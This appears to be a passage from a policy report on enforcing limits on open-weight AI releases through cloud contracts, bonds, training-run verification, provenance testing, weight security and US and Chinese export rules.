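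With a bond, the developer deposits money with a third party before training and forfeits the deposit if it breaks the contract. The provider does not have to collect from a start-up that may have spent everything by the time a court rules. But courts can treat a private bond as a penalty too, so a bond would be safer if a statute required it and made it payable to the government. Bonds also cost honest developers money. A developer that could earn 10% a year on its capital would give up about $30 million by locking away $100 million for three years. Someone would also have to decide when to return the deposit, since a model may remain dangerous for longer than a business can go without the money.

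The last remedy is to refuse the developer any further service. The provider can do this without proving financial loss, but it loses the customer's payments. Microsoft would have strong reasons to settle a dispute with OpenAI before refusing service, because it could lose $250 billion of additional Azure purchases.

### Why a published copy escapes the contract

Once the developer holds a copy of its model, it can run the model on any suitable hardware, including that of the provider's competitors. The provider then has leverage only over the developer's future work.

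If the developer gives the weights to another company privately, a well-written contract can require the developer to make each recipient sign the same terms and can give the provider the right to enforce those terms directly. This works only as long as everyone who receives a copy signs.

After an open release, a cloud provider cannot enforce its contract against people who download the weights, because they never agreed to it. Someone who persuaded the developer to break the contract might be liable for interfering with it, but ordinary users would not be. To act against them, the provider would need some right over the weights themselves. Trade secret law would not help, because it protects information only while it is secret. Copyright is also a poor option, since courts have not settled whether model weights can be copyrighted. If they can, the copyright would usually belong to the developer,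 which chose to publish the weights.

### When the penalty is large enough

The earlier formula for refusing chip shipments also fits a cloud contract, with a bond added to the loss. This version assumes that the provider punishes every breach it detects:

expected penalty = chance of detection × (bond + cost of lost service)

In this example with invented numbers, a developer values an open release at $200 million, perhaps because it would win users from a competitor. The developer has posted a $100 million bond, and losing its provider would cost it $300 million in delays and higher prices. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the provider will detect a breach, which for an open release mostly means proving that the published model came from a training run covered by the contract. The expected penalty is 0.6 × ($100 million + $300 million), or $240 million, so publishing is not worth it.

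If a rival provider has spare machines and doesn't ask about weights, losing the first provider costs the developer only $50 million. The expected penalty then falls to $90 million, and the developer publishes the weights.

| Invented case | Expected penalty | Does it deter a release worth $200 million? |
|---|---|---|
| No good alternative provider | 0.6 × ($100M + $300M) = $240M | Yes |
| A rival provider is available | 0.6 × ($100M + $50M) = $90M | No |
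| A rival is available, but detection is certain | 1.0 × ($100M + $50M) = $150M | No |
| A rival is available, and the bond is $300 million | 0.6 × ($300M + $50M) = $210M | Yes |
| No good alternative, but the provider punishes only 70% of the breaches it detects | 0.6 × 0.7 × ($100M + $300M) = $168M | No |

If the developer can switch to a rival provider, better detection cannot make the condition enforceable, because the developer has only $150 million to lose. The provider would need a bond of at least $283 million, and a developer with a choice of suppliers would be unlikely to post one. If the provider is the only good option, a detection rate of just over 50% is enough.

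Unit 8200's position resembled the cases in which a customer could turn to a rival provider. It reportedly had AWS as an alternative, Microsoft took seven weeks to act, and most of the wider military contract continued. OpenAI also has large contracts with two competing clouds. Customers like these probably stand to lose much less if one provider cuts them off than they spend on computing in total.

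### Objections to making providers the enforcers

The most damaging practical objection is that a provider that adopts a weight-release condition alone will lose customers to those that don't. A legislature could address this by requiring every provider above a certain size to include the same clause, demand the same bond, and turn away any developer that another provider has cut off for breaking the clause. In the example, that would restore the $300 million loss.

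Such a law would face the same constitutional challenge in the United States as a direct ban, and it would not cover developers that own their chips. It would also need an appeals process. If one provider's accusation could shut a company out of the whole market, a mistaken match between two models could put an innocent developer out of business.

Cloud companies also have commercial interests in the models they would police. Microsoft and Amazon have both committed money to OpenAI, and Google rents computing power to developers that compete with its Gemini models. A published model can take customers from these businesses, so a provider might enforce the rule more strictly against a competitor than against a partner. It might also be tempted to allow releases, because customers rent machines to run open models too. The law could reduce the conflict by applying the same limit to the provider's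 own models and sending disputed cases to an independent panel like the one in the Microsoft-OpenAI agreement.

Antitrust law makes a voluntary industry agreement risky. If the largest cloud companies jointly promised to forbid open release, they would be competitors agreeing to keep free products off the market and to boycott the companies that make them. A safety motive might not protect them, since the Supreme Court in 1978 rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. A statute would remove most of this risk, because a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its competitors. Each provider could also adopt the clause independently, but then the competition problem returns.

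Foreign governments object to leaving this power with American companies. Berger warns that if providers often cut off security agencies, those agencies may stop relying on private suppliers, particularly foreign ones. The EU already describes its Grand Challenge model as "sovereign" and trains it on European machines. A US law requiring American cloud providers to police the release of weights would give other governments another reason to pay for their own computing capacity, and developers that wanted to publish weights could move there. Allied governments could adopt the same duty and enforce it through their own regulators, which would address the complaint about American control but would not persuade a government that wants open release, as the European Commission does.

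Developers would also worry about trade secrets. An auditor who inspects the systems holding the weights may learn how the developer trained the model, and the provider that sent the auditor may sell a competing one. The contract could require an independent auditor and limit the report to a few facts, such as whether the weights were encrypted and who had copied them. But billing records would rarely reveal a copied model, so the developer would still have to trust an outside auditor with its access logs.

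## Checking after training what was done with the weights

An auditor who arrives after training can largely establish which weights the run produced if the training records are good. Statistical tests can often link a published model to the weights it was copied or derived from. The auditor also needs to find out whether unpublished weights are still secure, but no inspection can currently prove that a secret copy does not exist.

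### Registering the weights

A developer can register its weights without showing them to anyone by using a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same string, and changing even one weight changes the string. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that matches a given string, so a developer that gives the hash to its compute provider can't later pass off a different file as the registered model.

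The hash shows only that the developer had the file. A company that trained a very large model could submit the hash of a small one. To rule this out, the developer also has to keep a training transcript: the data in the order they were used, the code and settings, and the checkpoints saved during training.

1. Before training, the developer lodges hashes of its data, code and settings.
2. At regular intervals during training, it saves a checkpoint and lodges that hash too.
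3. At the end, it lodges the hash of the final weights and declares how many operations the run took.
4. For an audit, the auditor picks several pairs of neighboring checkpoints at random. The developer produces the files, and the auditor confirms that they match the lodged hashes.
5. The auditor loads the earlier checkpoint of each pair, repeats the training up to the later one, and compares the result with the developer's.

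The developer has to make this record during the run, because a finished model reveals little about how it was trained. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reviews research showing that tests on finished models cannot reliably determine whether a particular document was in the training data.

A dishonest developer could still hand over a truthful transcript for one model while hiding another training run. To detect hidden runs, Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed gathering evidence from the chips. At random moments, each chip's built-in software would copy the slice of weights in its memory and store a hash of the copy where the owner could not alter it. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips, and the owner would have to produce a transcript that explained every hash they found.

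The sample of chips that inspectors examine can be small. Suppose an owner has 100,000 H100s, each of which saves a snapshot about every ten days, and uses some of them for a run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations. Shavit calculates that inspectors would need to examine about 60 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days. Finishing the run in 30 days would occupy about half of the owner's chips, so even a handful chosen at random would probably include one of them. If the run could be anywhere among ten million chips, the number rises to about 6,000 a year.

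This scheme depends on software that the owner cannot tamper with, and Shavit acknowledged that many chips already sold lacked the necessary security features. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated the feasibility of logging weights on chips as medium and put it one to five years away. Until such logging exists, an auditor looking for a hidden run must rely mainly on the provider's usage records, which can show that a customer used far more computing power than its transcripts explain.

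### Re-running samples of a training run

Repeating a whole training run would take as much computing as the original and would not produce the same weights. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and chips working in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which can slightly change the rounded result. These small differences grow as training continues.

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) measured how quickly this happens. They wanted a developer to be able to prove that it had trained a model, for example in an ownership dispute. They trained two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, on sets of 50,000 small images, with 200 passes through each set. Then they repeated the training with the same starting weights and data order. They measured the difference between models on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means as far apart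 as two models trained separately.

Repeating the entire ResNet-20 run gave a distance of about 0.96, so the copy was almost as different as an unrelated model. Software settings meant to remove randomness only reduced this to 0.57. But when Jia and colleagues restarted from the developer's checkpoint and repeated a single step, the distance was about 0.001. An auditor can therefore check short stretches of training even though they cannot reproduce the full run. Saving a checkpoint about once per pass through the data, which many developers did anyway, kept the error well below 1.

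In their scheme, the auditor repeats the stretches of training in which the weights changed most, since a faked record is likely to contain sudden jumps. A developer that started from an existing model must also supply the proof for that model. Otherwise it could take someone else's finished weights, train them for a few more steps and claim that its starting weights happened to be very good by luck.

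Later researchers found ways to forge such proofs. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) added two defenses. The first makes the random starting weights and the order of the data depend on a hash of the data. Changing one character of the data afterward completely changes the required order, so a developer can't easily invent an innocent data set that leads to the finished model. The second uses the fact that a model is briefly better at predicting text it has just seen. An auditor can test each checkpoint on a small sample of the data that the developer claims to have used just before saving it.

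Choi and colleagues tested these checks on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, which they trained for 18,000 steps, and on public models with up to a billion weights. When the auditor sampled 1% of the data, the checks took about 1.3% as much computing as the original training. They detected when a developer had joined two training runs together. A developer could use this trick to appear to stay under a compute threshold by training a model for months, attaching the last few weeks to the beginning of a much smaller run, and reporting only the result.

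The checks missed small amounts of extra data added to a few segments. They also do not work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates its training data during the run and nobody can specify it in advance. Being unable to check reinforcement learning matters much more now than it did in 2023.

Repeating a segment isn't foolproof either. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a developer whose "training" code overwrites the old weights with new ones hidden in the data. An auditor who ran this code would get exactly the expected checkpoint, so someone has to read the code as well as run it.

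### What the methods could do by late 2026

Researchers have since made training repeatable. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), the developer logs its rounding decisions and shares them with the auditor. With this method, three types of Nvidia chip produced identical results for ResNet-50 and GPT-2. If the developer and the auditor disagree about the final model, they can compare hashes from the midpoint of the run, then from the midpoint of the half where the disagreement arose, and so on. In a run of a million steps, about 20 comparisons are enough to find the step where their results diverged.

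In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 48 H100s in a way that lets anyone repeat any step on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same result. They published the data, the code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every hundred steps. Volunteers can each verify a few steps and together cover the whole run. Training this way took about five times as much chip time as usual. With the same overhead, a 90-day frontier run would need either five times as many chips or about 450 days.

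*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method that needs less computation. As the model trains, a program records a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after every step, along with a hash of the data. Each record has to begin where the previous one ended, so the developer can't leave out part of the training unnoticed. The program also repeats a random 1% of the steps to confirm that they produced the recorded result. An auditor can then check whether a finished model matches the end of the record. The method slowed training by at most 19% for a model with two billion weights.

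If a developer falsifies *k* steps, the chance that the program repeats at least one of them is:

1 − 0.99^k

A single false step would escape detection 99% of the time. The chance of detection rises to 63% with 100 false steps and to over 99% with 500. This suits a compute threshold well, because a developer would have to falsify thousands of steps to hide a large part of a long run.

However, the program runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma's fast version relies on disguised code that they assume the developer cannot copy or alter. That may be safe enough for academic leaderboards, their main application, but a company with hundreds of engineers and a billion-dollar model at stake might break it. The method also certifies only the updates to the weights. For reinforcement learning, the auditor would need separate evidence of how the model generated its attempts.

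Developers would also rather not show an auditor their data and code. Shavit suggested running the checks on a "trusted cluster", a set of machines that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually remove the need for one, because they let a developer prove a mathematical statement about its model without revealing anything else. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), some of these proofs certify every update in a training run, while others need less computation and certify a single property, such as how well a registered checkpoint performs on inputs the auditor chooses. A single-property proof of this kind would not establish how much computing power the developer used.

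Proofs that cover every update are far from practical for frontier models. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates proving times for models with up to 13 billion weights by timing individual operations on artificial numbers and adding up the results. Nobody appears to have certified a complete frontier training run by any of these methods. The largest model Liu and Sharma tested had about 1/500 as many weights as a trillion-weight model, and they ran it on two chips.

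### Comparing weights

Once someone publishes a model, the easiest check is to compare its hash with the registered one. A match proves that the files are identical, but a mismatch doesn't rule out that the published model descends from the registered one, because rounding the weights or changing one of them gives a new hash. To check for descent, the auditor needs both sets of weights and a provenance test. The developer must therefore keep the original file, and the contract should say for how long.

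*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes tests for whether two models were trained independently. A language model contains many thousands of small parts called hidden units. Swapping two of them, along with their connections, changes the file but not the model's answers. When two models are trained from separate random starts, there is no reason for unit 500 in one to resemble unit 500 in the other. When a developer fine-tunes an existing model, the units mostly stay where they were.

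The auditor measures how closely the two models match, unit by unit, then shuffles the units of one model many times and measures again. The result is a p-value, the probability of seeing such a close match if the models were independent:

p = (1 + number of shuffles that match at least as well) ÷ (1 + total number of shuffles)

If none of 999 shuffles matches as well as the original order, the p-value is 1/1,000. *Independence Tests for Language Models* reports experiments on 21 public models of the same design, whose documentation showed which were related. These models form 210 pairs, and the tests were effective at telling related models from independent ones.

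A developer that wanted to hide a model's origin could shuffle its units before publishing. The paper's more robust test for harder cases also worked well in practice. But that test was tried mainly on openly documented models, and a developer facing a large penalty would have more reason to look for its weaknesses.

An auditor who checks many models for a match needs a stricter p-value threshold. A threshold of 1 in 1,000 is strict for a single suspect model, but would produce about 100 false matches if the auditor compared a registered model with 100,000 models on a public website. Keeping the expected number of false matches to 0.01 would require a threshold of 1 in 10 million.

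Even a genuine match may not mean that one developer copied another, because many start from the same public model. Two companies that each fine-tune Llama, for example, have related models. The test also doesn't show which model came first. An auditor needs the training transcript to rule out a common ancestor, and the dated hash to show when the registered model existed.

### Comparing answers

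If a company offers a suspect model only through an API, the auditor can't examine its weights and has to compare its answers with those of the registered model. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) measured how similar two models' outputs were and compared this with the similarity between unrelated models. On two collections with more than 600 models in total, their test found 80 to 90% of the derived models. Between 5 and 10% of the models it flagged as derived were not.

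That is good enough to start an investigation but not to justify cutting off a developer's computing power. The share of accusations that are wrong would also rise if derived models were rare, as it does for a classifier looking for rare frontier training runs. The largest models in the study had four billion weights, so its error rates may not hold for frontier models.

A developer's training records can strengthen the evidence. Language models tend to memorize text from late in training better than text from early in training. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) builds a test on this. If a suspect model's memorization of certain documents follows the order in which the registered model was trained on them, and the developer chose that order at random, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. The paper covers cases where the auditor can query the model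 and cases where the auditor has only text it may have produced. It also warns that simpler comparisons of outputs are not always reliable.

*Stemma* (2026) describes a test that needs only ordinary text answers from the suspect model and full access to the original. The test allows for normal changes a company might make when adapting a model or offering it to customers, but it assumes that nobody has altered the model or its interface to evade the test. A company that had broken a weight-release condition could recognize the test questions and send them to a different model, so the auditor would have to disguise both the questions and the account used to ask them.

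### Fine-tuning, merging and distillation

How well a test works depends on what someone did to the registered model before publishing it.

| Change to the registered model | Hash | Weight comparison | Answer comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Matches | Unnecessary | Unnecessary |
| Quantized (weights stored less precisely) | No match | Should show a clear link | Usually shows a link |
| Fine-tuned | No match | Usually shows a link | Often shows a link, with some errors |
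| Merged with another model | No match | Can show a link to each parent, but not how much each contributed | Less reliable |
| Distilled into a new model | No match | Shows nothing if the new model had its own random start | May show similarity, but cannot prove the cause |

Merging usually means averaging the weights of two models of the same design. Those models often share a public ancestor, so a link to the registered model may predate the training run that the contract covers. The auditor would have to show that the merged model contains changes from that run, for example by comparing it with both the public ancestor and the registered model.

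A distilled model need not contain any of the original's weights, so a weight comparison would correctly find the two models independent. The two may give similar answers, but the new model could also have learned those from text that the original's users had posted online. A developer could get around a ban on open release by distilling its own model and publishing the result. The contract would have to cover distilled models explicitly, and the auditor would need the new model's training records to prove a breach.

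### Inspecting the security of unpublished weights

A contract that requires "secure" weights has to specify which attackers they should be secure against. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), provides the usual scale of five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker a system should be able to stop.

| Security level | Attacker the system should stop |
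|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups |
| SL5 | A leading state that has made the weights a top priority |

The report identifies 38 ways to attack weights and estimates which attackers could carry out each one, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. This makes the levels more informative than the AI Diffusion Rule's list of controls, which did not specify an attacker. But a list is easier to audit, because an inspector can check whether a door has a guard, while deciding whether security is "able to stop a cybercrime syndicate" requires a judgment about attacks that have not happened.

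The levels therefore need detailed requirements before a provider can write them into a contract. The newsletter *Securing AI from exfiltration* reports that the SL5 Task Force has been building prototypes and trying to turn the highest level into a standard that AI companies can adopt. A provider that wanted to include such a condition today would probably have to write its own checklist for the chosen level and have an independent auditor decide whether the developer met it.

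The auditor would first ask the developer to list every place it keeps a full copy of the weights. The list may be longer than expected. *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, notes that some weights still sit on researchers' own machines, though companies are increasingly confining them to data centers. The auditor can hash each listed copy to confirm that it is the registered model, and check who has the encryption keys and whether former employees' accounts still work. A team of hired hackers can then try to steal a dummy file the same size as the weights.

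These checks can show that a developer's security is poor. They can also show that the developer's logs contain no suspicious transfer, provided that the people who could steal the weights can't edit the logs. But they cannot rule out that someone has copied the weights, because copying a file leaves the original in place, whereas nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and notice that some is missing. Shavit, who drew on nuclear inspections for his own scheme, accepted that people could copy the weights from a forbidden training run undetectably, and set that problem aside.

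Looking for large transfers helps only partly. A thief could quantize a trillion-weight model to four bits per weight, which would cut the transfer from two terabytes to half a terabyte, and could spread it over several weeks. An annual inspection might also come eleven months after the theft, when the developer may no longer have the relevant logs.

One partial remedy is to make each authorized copy slightly different by changing a few weights in ways that don't affect the model's answers. If a copy turns up in public, the developer can tell which one leaked. This works best if the thief publishes the file unchanged, since further training could blur the marks. The developer gets no warning while the copy stays private.

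A rival can also benefit without taking the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the security levels to the techniques and know-how behind a model, and lists 44 ways to steal them. A company can guard weights by keeping them in a few places, but as RAND points out, know-how is spread across documents, messages and people's heads. A rival that learned a training method from a former employee could build an equivalent model. A provenance test would show no link, and no one would have broken a condition that covered only weights.

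### A similar model, eight months later

Suppose a company called Alder trains a model called Kestrel on rented machines. The run takes 90 days and 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Alder's contract forbids it from publishing the weights or giving them to anyone else. Alder files hashes of its data and checkpoints, and then, on March 1, a hash of the final weights. On November 1, an unknown company publishes a model called Plover, whose answers are very similar to Kestrel's.

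The auditor compares the two hashes and finds no match, as expected. Alder then has to produce Kestrel's weights for a closer comparison. The lodged hash is most useful here, because without it Alder could hand over some other model and pass the test. If Alder says it has deleted the file, the contract should treat that as a breach.

The auditor runs a weight comparison with 99,999 shuffles, and none matches as well as the original order, so the p-value is 1/100,000. Since the auditor had only one suspect, coincidence is very unlikely. Alder suggests that both models might descend from the same public model, but its own transcript shows that Kestrel began with random weights. That rules out both a common ancestor and Kestrel's descent from Plover.

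The auditor then compares Plover with Kestrel's checkpoints and finds that it is closest to the one from day 50, so someone apparently took the weights before training had finished. By day 50, the run had used only about 0.67 × 10^26 operations. If the contract covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, Alder can argue that it doesn't cover the published model, even though it would cover the finished one.

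The test also cannot show how the weights left the company. Alder may have published them under another name or sold them, an employee may have leaked them, or a hacker may have stolen them. The auditor would need access logs, payment records and company registrations to tell these cases apart. The contract could instead make Alder responsible for every copy, however it got out, so that the provider could impose the agreed penalty without establishing the cause. That would give Alder a strong reason to improve its security, but it would also punish a company that met every security requirement and was still robbed by a foreign intelligence service. A fairer rule would excuse Alder if it could show that it had maintained the agreed security level, but a dishonest developer could then arrange a theft.

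If the weight comparison had found no link, distillation would be the most likely explanation. Alder's records might show that a customer sent Kestrel millions of questions during the summer. That customer might have broken Alder's terms of use, but Alder would not have transferred any weights.

The investigation began only because Plover was public. If its owner had offered it through an API, the auditor could only have compared answers, and the owner could have interfered with the test. If the owner had been an intelligence agency that used the model only on its own machines, the auditor would have had no suspect model to test. Alder's hashes would still match, its transcript would still be accurate, and the next inspection would still find Kestrel where Alder said it was.

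## Which open-weight developers the conditions would bind

An audit clause or a registered hash only constrains a developer that has accepted it. The developers of the strongest open-weight models of late 2026 include the Chinese companies Z.ai (GLM), Moonshot AI (Kimi), DeepSeek and Xiaomi (MiMo), France's Mistral AI and the American company Meta. Whether a supplier could hold any of them to a weight-release condition depends mostly on where they get their training chips, which is often hard to establish.

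### Where the six developers get their chips

Developers often don't say what hardware they used. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found that nearly every major lab used Nvidia chips in training, but it could not determine the hardware for more than 40% of the models it examined.

Moonshot is the best documented of the six, though mainly through anonymous sources and a US accusation. In July 2026, it released the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to The Information, as summarized in Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*, Moonshot trained K3 partly on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US rules keep out of China. No single supplier had enough, so Moonshot combined machines from at least two Chinese cloud companies. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser,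 accused Moonshot of using GB300 servers in Thailand, probably for training.

Moonshot kept looking for chips abroad. Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia* (2026) relays a CNBC report that the company discussed renting clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwell chips in Europe, mainly to serve users. None of CNBC's sources said a deal had closed. The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026) reported, days after the November rule on remote access took effect, that Moonshot had abandoned a contract for Blackwell chips there. It had agreed to pay about half the price up front, whereas such contracts typically require around 15%.

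DeepSeek described the hardware for its V3 model in a research paper. As Gregory Allen told Congress, the final training run took 2,788,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China until US rules stopped the sales in late 2023. The hardware used for V3 does not establish which chips trained DeepSeek's current models.

Z.ai has said it trained an image model on Huawei chips, but that statement doesn't cover its main GLM language models. BIS put the company, then called Zhipu, on the Entity List in January 2025, so American suppliers need a license to send it any item subject to the EAR. The chips Xiaomi used to train MiMo are unconfirmed.

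Mistral uses Nvidia chips. It has rented computing capacity from cloud companies and is building its own computing service in France. Meta trains mostly on its own machines in US data centers and rents extra capacity. Many of its machines use Nvidia chips.

Chinese developers as a group also use smuggled chips and rent a lot of computing power offshore. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that offshore rentals supply two-fifths of China's AI computing power.

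### What a contract or a license could reach

| Developer | Training chips | Could a cloud clause reach it? | Could an export license reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Nvidia, reportedly rented in China and Thailand | Yes, if the provider imposes one | Yes, through data centers outside China |
| DeepSeek | Nvidia H800s for V3; current models unconfirmed | Not on machines it owns | Only if it needs new American chips |
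| Z.ai | Huawei for an image model; main GLM models unconfirmed | Unknown | Not for a model trained on Huawei chips |
| Xiaomi | Unconfirmed | Unknown | Possibly, through its phone chips |
| Mistral | Nvidia, both rented and its own | Yes, on rented machines | Not ordinarily, for chips used in France |
| Meta | Mostly its own, in the United States | Only on rented machines | No |

On this evidence, Moonshot is the only one of the four Chinese developers that both cloud contracts and chip export licenses could plausibly reach. Even in Moonshot's case, a Chinese cloud company has no reason of its own to forbid publication. An American seller would have to pass the duty down, as the H200 license terms do for undisclosed transfers of weights. But Beijing has been blocking H200 imports, so few Chinese developers may train under those terms.

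Xiaomi is listed because it needs a license for a smartphone processor. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, explained on ChinaTalk that the November rule also requires Chinese companies to get a license before the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes relatively advanced chips for them. BIS could in theory demand promises about MiMo's weights in return for the license, but the processor has little to do with the model, and there is no sign that BIS has considered it.

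McGuire expects Chinese companies to move their rentals from Malaysia to Northern Virginia, because the November rule doesn't cover data centers in the United States. A clause in an American cloud contract would then be the main way to bind them, and it would be easier to enforce than one in Malaysia because both the machines and the provider would be under US jurisdiction.

A compute threshold set too high could exempt the developers these conditions would otherwise bind. ChinaTalk (2026) cites Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10^25 operations. A ban on publishing models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the usual American threshold, would therefore not have covered any Chinese model released by late October 2026, even if every Chinese developer had agreed to it.

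Limits on the number of chips have a similar weakness. The November rule lets a foreign data center rent up to 757 H100s to Chinese customers without a license. An H800 computes as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly, so DeepSeek's final V3 run would have taken:

2,788,000 chip-hours ÷ 757 chips ≈ 3,683 hours, or about five months

DeepSeek's V3 dates from December 2024 and is far behind current models. But an equally efficient developer could train a model of that size without anyone in the supply chain having to apply for a license.

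Khawam's argument that export controls work only at the right chokepoints fits Moonshot's Indonesian deal, where the US government acted before the developer had the computing power. Washington would have much less leverage if Z.ai trained a model on Huawei chips in China and published it from there. For Meta, the obvious time to act is before publication, but the company needs no export license for its American chips, and a direct order would face a First Amendment challenge.

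### Would developers switch to Chinese chips?

A developer that wants to publish its weights could avoid an American condition by using Chinese hardware. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes such a shift after the US chip restrictions of 2022, when Chinese researchers could no longer count on Nvidia and it became rational to plan for other hardware. A weight-release condition would add to that incentive, and the United States would lose influence over the developers it most wanted to bind.

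The best reply is that China cannot make enough chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, its output would be less than half of Nvidia's. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, and that American chips will supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027. Huawei is also short of memory. Chinese suppliers made the memory for only about 16% of its 2026 AI chips, and the rest depended on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes.

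Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that more than 90% of the 130 Chinese language models it examined, released between 2017 and 2024, had used Western hardware. The data predate the latest restrictions and Huawei's newest systems, so they are weak evidence of which chips a developer would choose today. More recently, Moonshot was willing to pay half the price of its Indonesian contract in advance, which is evidence that Chinese chips were not yet an adequate substitute.

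However, the shortage affects the whole country more than any one company. Beijing could direct its limited supply of Huawei chips to one or two developers of open models. Having to use Huawei chips would still slow most Chinese developers, but it might not slow the favored ones, and one strong release is enough to defeat the purpose of a condition.

A developer offered the condition would weigh the extra computing power against what it gains from publishing its weights. 80,000 Hours estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, partly because they give their best models away. A company that earns so little from access to its models depends on open release to win users and might refuse the condition. Another company might accept, expecting to earn more by selling access to a better model.

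The burden could also fall mostly on honest customers. A data center that follows the rules has to question its customers and may lose business to one that doesn't. According to Infobae, one of CNBC's sources said Moonshot's talks with providers continued after the White House accusation, so some operators were evidently still willing to deal with it.

Ryan Fedasiuk, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, told the Hindustan Times (*US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*) that the November rule should not be a large burden, because operators can comply by collecting basic information about their customers. He is probably right about identity checks. A weight-release condition would take more work, because someone would have to keep training records, inspect security and handle disputes over derived models. A high threshold would exempt small customers,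 but the Chinese training runs show that it could also exempt the developers the condition was meant for.

The companies that would have to impose the terms oppose restricting open weights. In August 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 20 other companies signed a letter rejecting a ban, and OpenAI joined them days later, according to CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*. In the copy Microsoft published (2026), the companies argue that the United States needs a strong open ecosystem and that open models give Americans more control over the technology they rely on. Nvidia and Microsoft also profit when people run downloaded models.

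In early November, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had nevertheless asked cloud companies to sell at least 51% of their services to customers outside China. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* describes the same request as a 49% limit on Chinese customers. The request concerns who uses the chips, but it shows that a dominant seller can try to influence what happens in data centers it doesn't own.

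### China's draft limit on exporting models

Beijing can regulate the four Chinese developers more easily than Washington can. In July 2026, according to a Reuters report cited by CNAS (2026), China's Commerce Ministry called in Alibaba, Z.ai and ByteDance to discuss options for limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, including barring public release.

On October 16, the ministry published Announcement 48, a draft of 40 additions to China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a license. According to ChinaTalk's analysis, 14 of the additions are bans and 26 are license requirements. The additions cover many fields, including several parts of the AI industry.

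For large models, the draft would require a license to export the weights, important checkpoints, underlying source code and certain training methods. A model is covered if it meets any one of these tests:

- Its training took at least 10^26 operations.
- It has at least two trillion weights.
- It has reached a "global leading" level, which the draft explains as a place in the world's top ten on measures such as overall performance, specialized ability, safety or number of uses.

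The second test, which is based on a model's total weights, matters most for now. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above two trillion weights, including Kimi K3 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models. Chinese developers often keep training compute low by building models that use only a small part of their weights for each answer, but the second test still covers these models. A developer can avoid the test by making its next model slightly smaller. The developer would still have to stay out of every relevant top ten, and the draft does not say which rankings count.

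The license requirements are only proposals, and the ministry allowed a month for comments, but a registration duty took effect at once. Until the final catalogue applies, a company must register before it sells a listed technology abroad, licenses it to a foreign party or passes control of it to a foreign owner. The ministry can extend the duty to other cases. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that introduced such an interim system.

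None of those cases clearly describes posting weights on a website. An open-source license gives people abroad permission to use the model, so the ministry could call publication a form of licensing. The registration form also includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open release. The ministry has said that the restriction does not cover technology that is already public. That protects Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, but Moonshot might still need permission to publish K4. This exemption also gives developers a reason to publish large models before the final rule arrives.

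| | China's draft | A US condition on chips |
|---|---|---|
| Source of control | Authority over Chinese companies and their technology | The developer's need for American chips |
| A model trained on Huawei chips | Covered if it meets a test | Not covered |
| A model trained by Mistral or Meta | Not covered | Covered only if the supply terms reach it |
| Open release of a new model | Undecided | Possible, but no published term clearly forbids it |
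| Enforcement against a Chinese developer | Direct, at home | Indirect, mostly through suppliers |

Beijing's limit would therefore close much of the gap that an American condition leaves, but for China's own reasons. ChinaTalk divides the AI controls into those protecting intellectual property and those protecting state security. A license officer might let a Chinese company share a dangerous model with a friendly government but stop it from publishing a harmless one that contains valuable engineering.

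In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke reads the draft as a demonstration that Beijing can shut off the supply of open models, even though it isn't doing so now. That seems the most reasonable interpretation while the treatment of open release is undecided. China has gained a great deal of influence from open models and would lose some of it by restricting them.

### Who would lose access to open models

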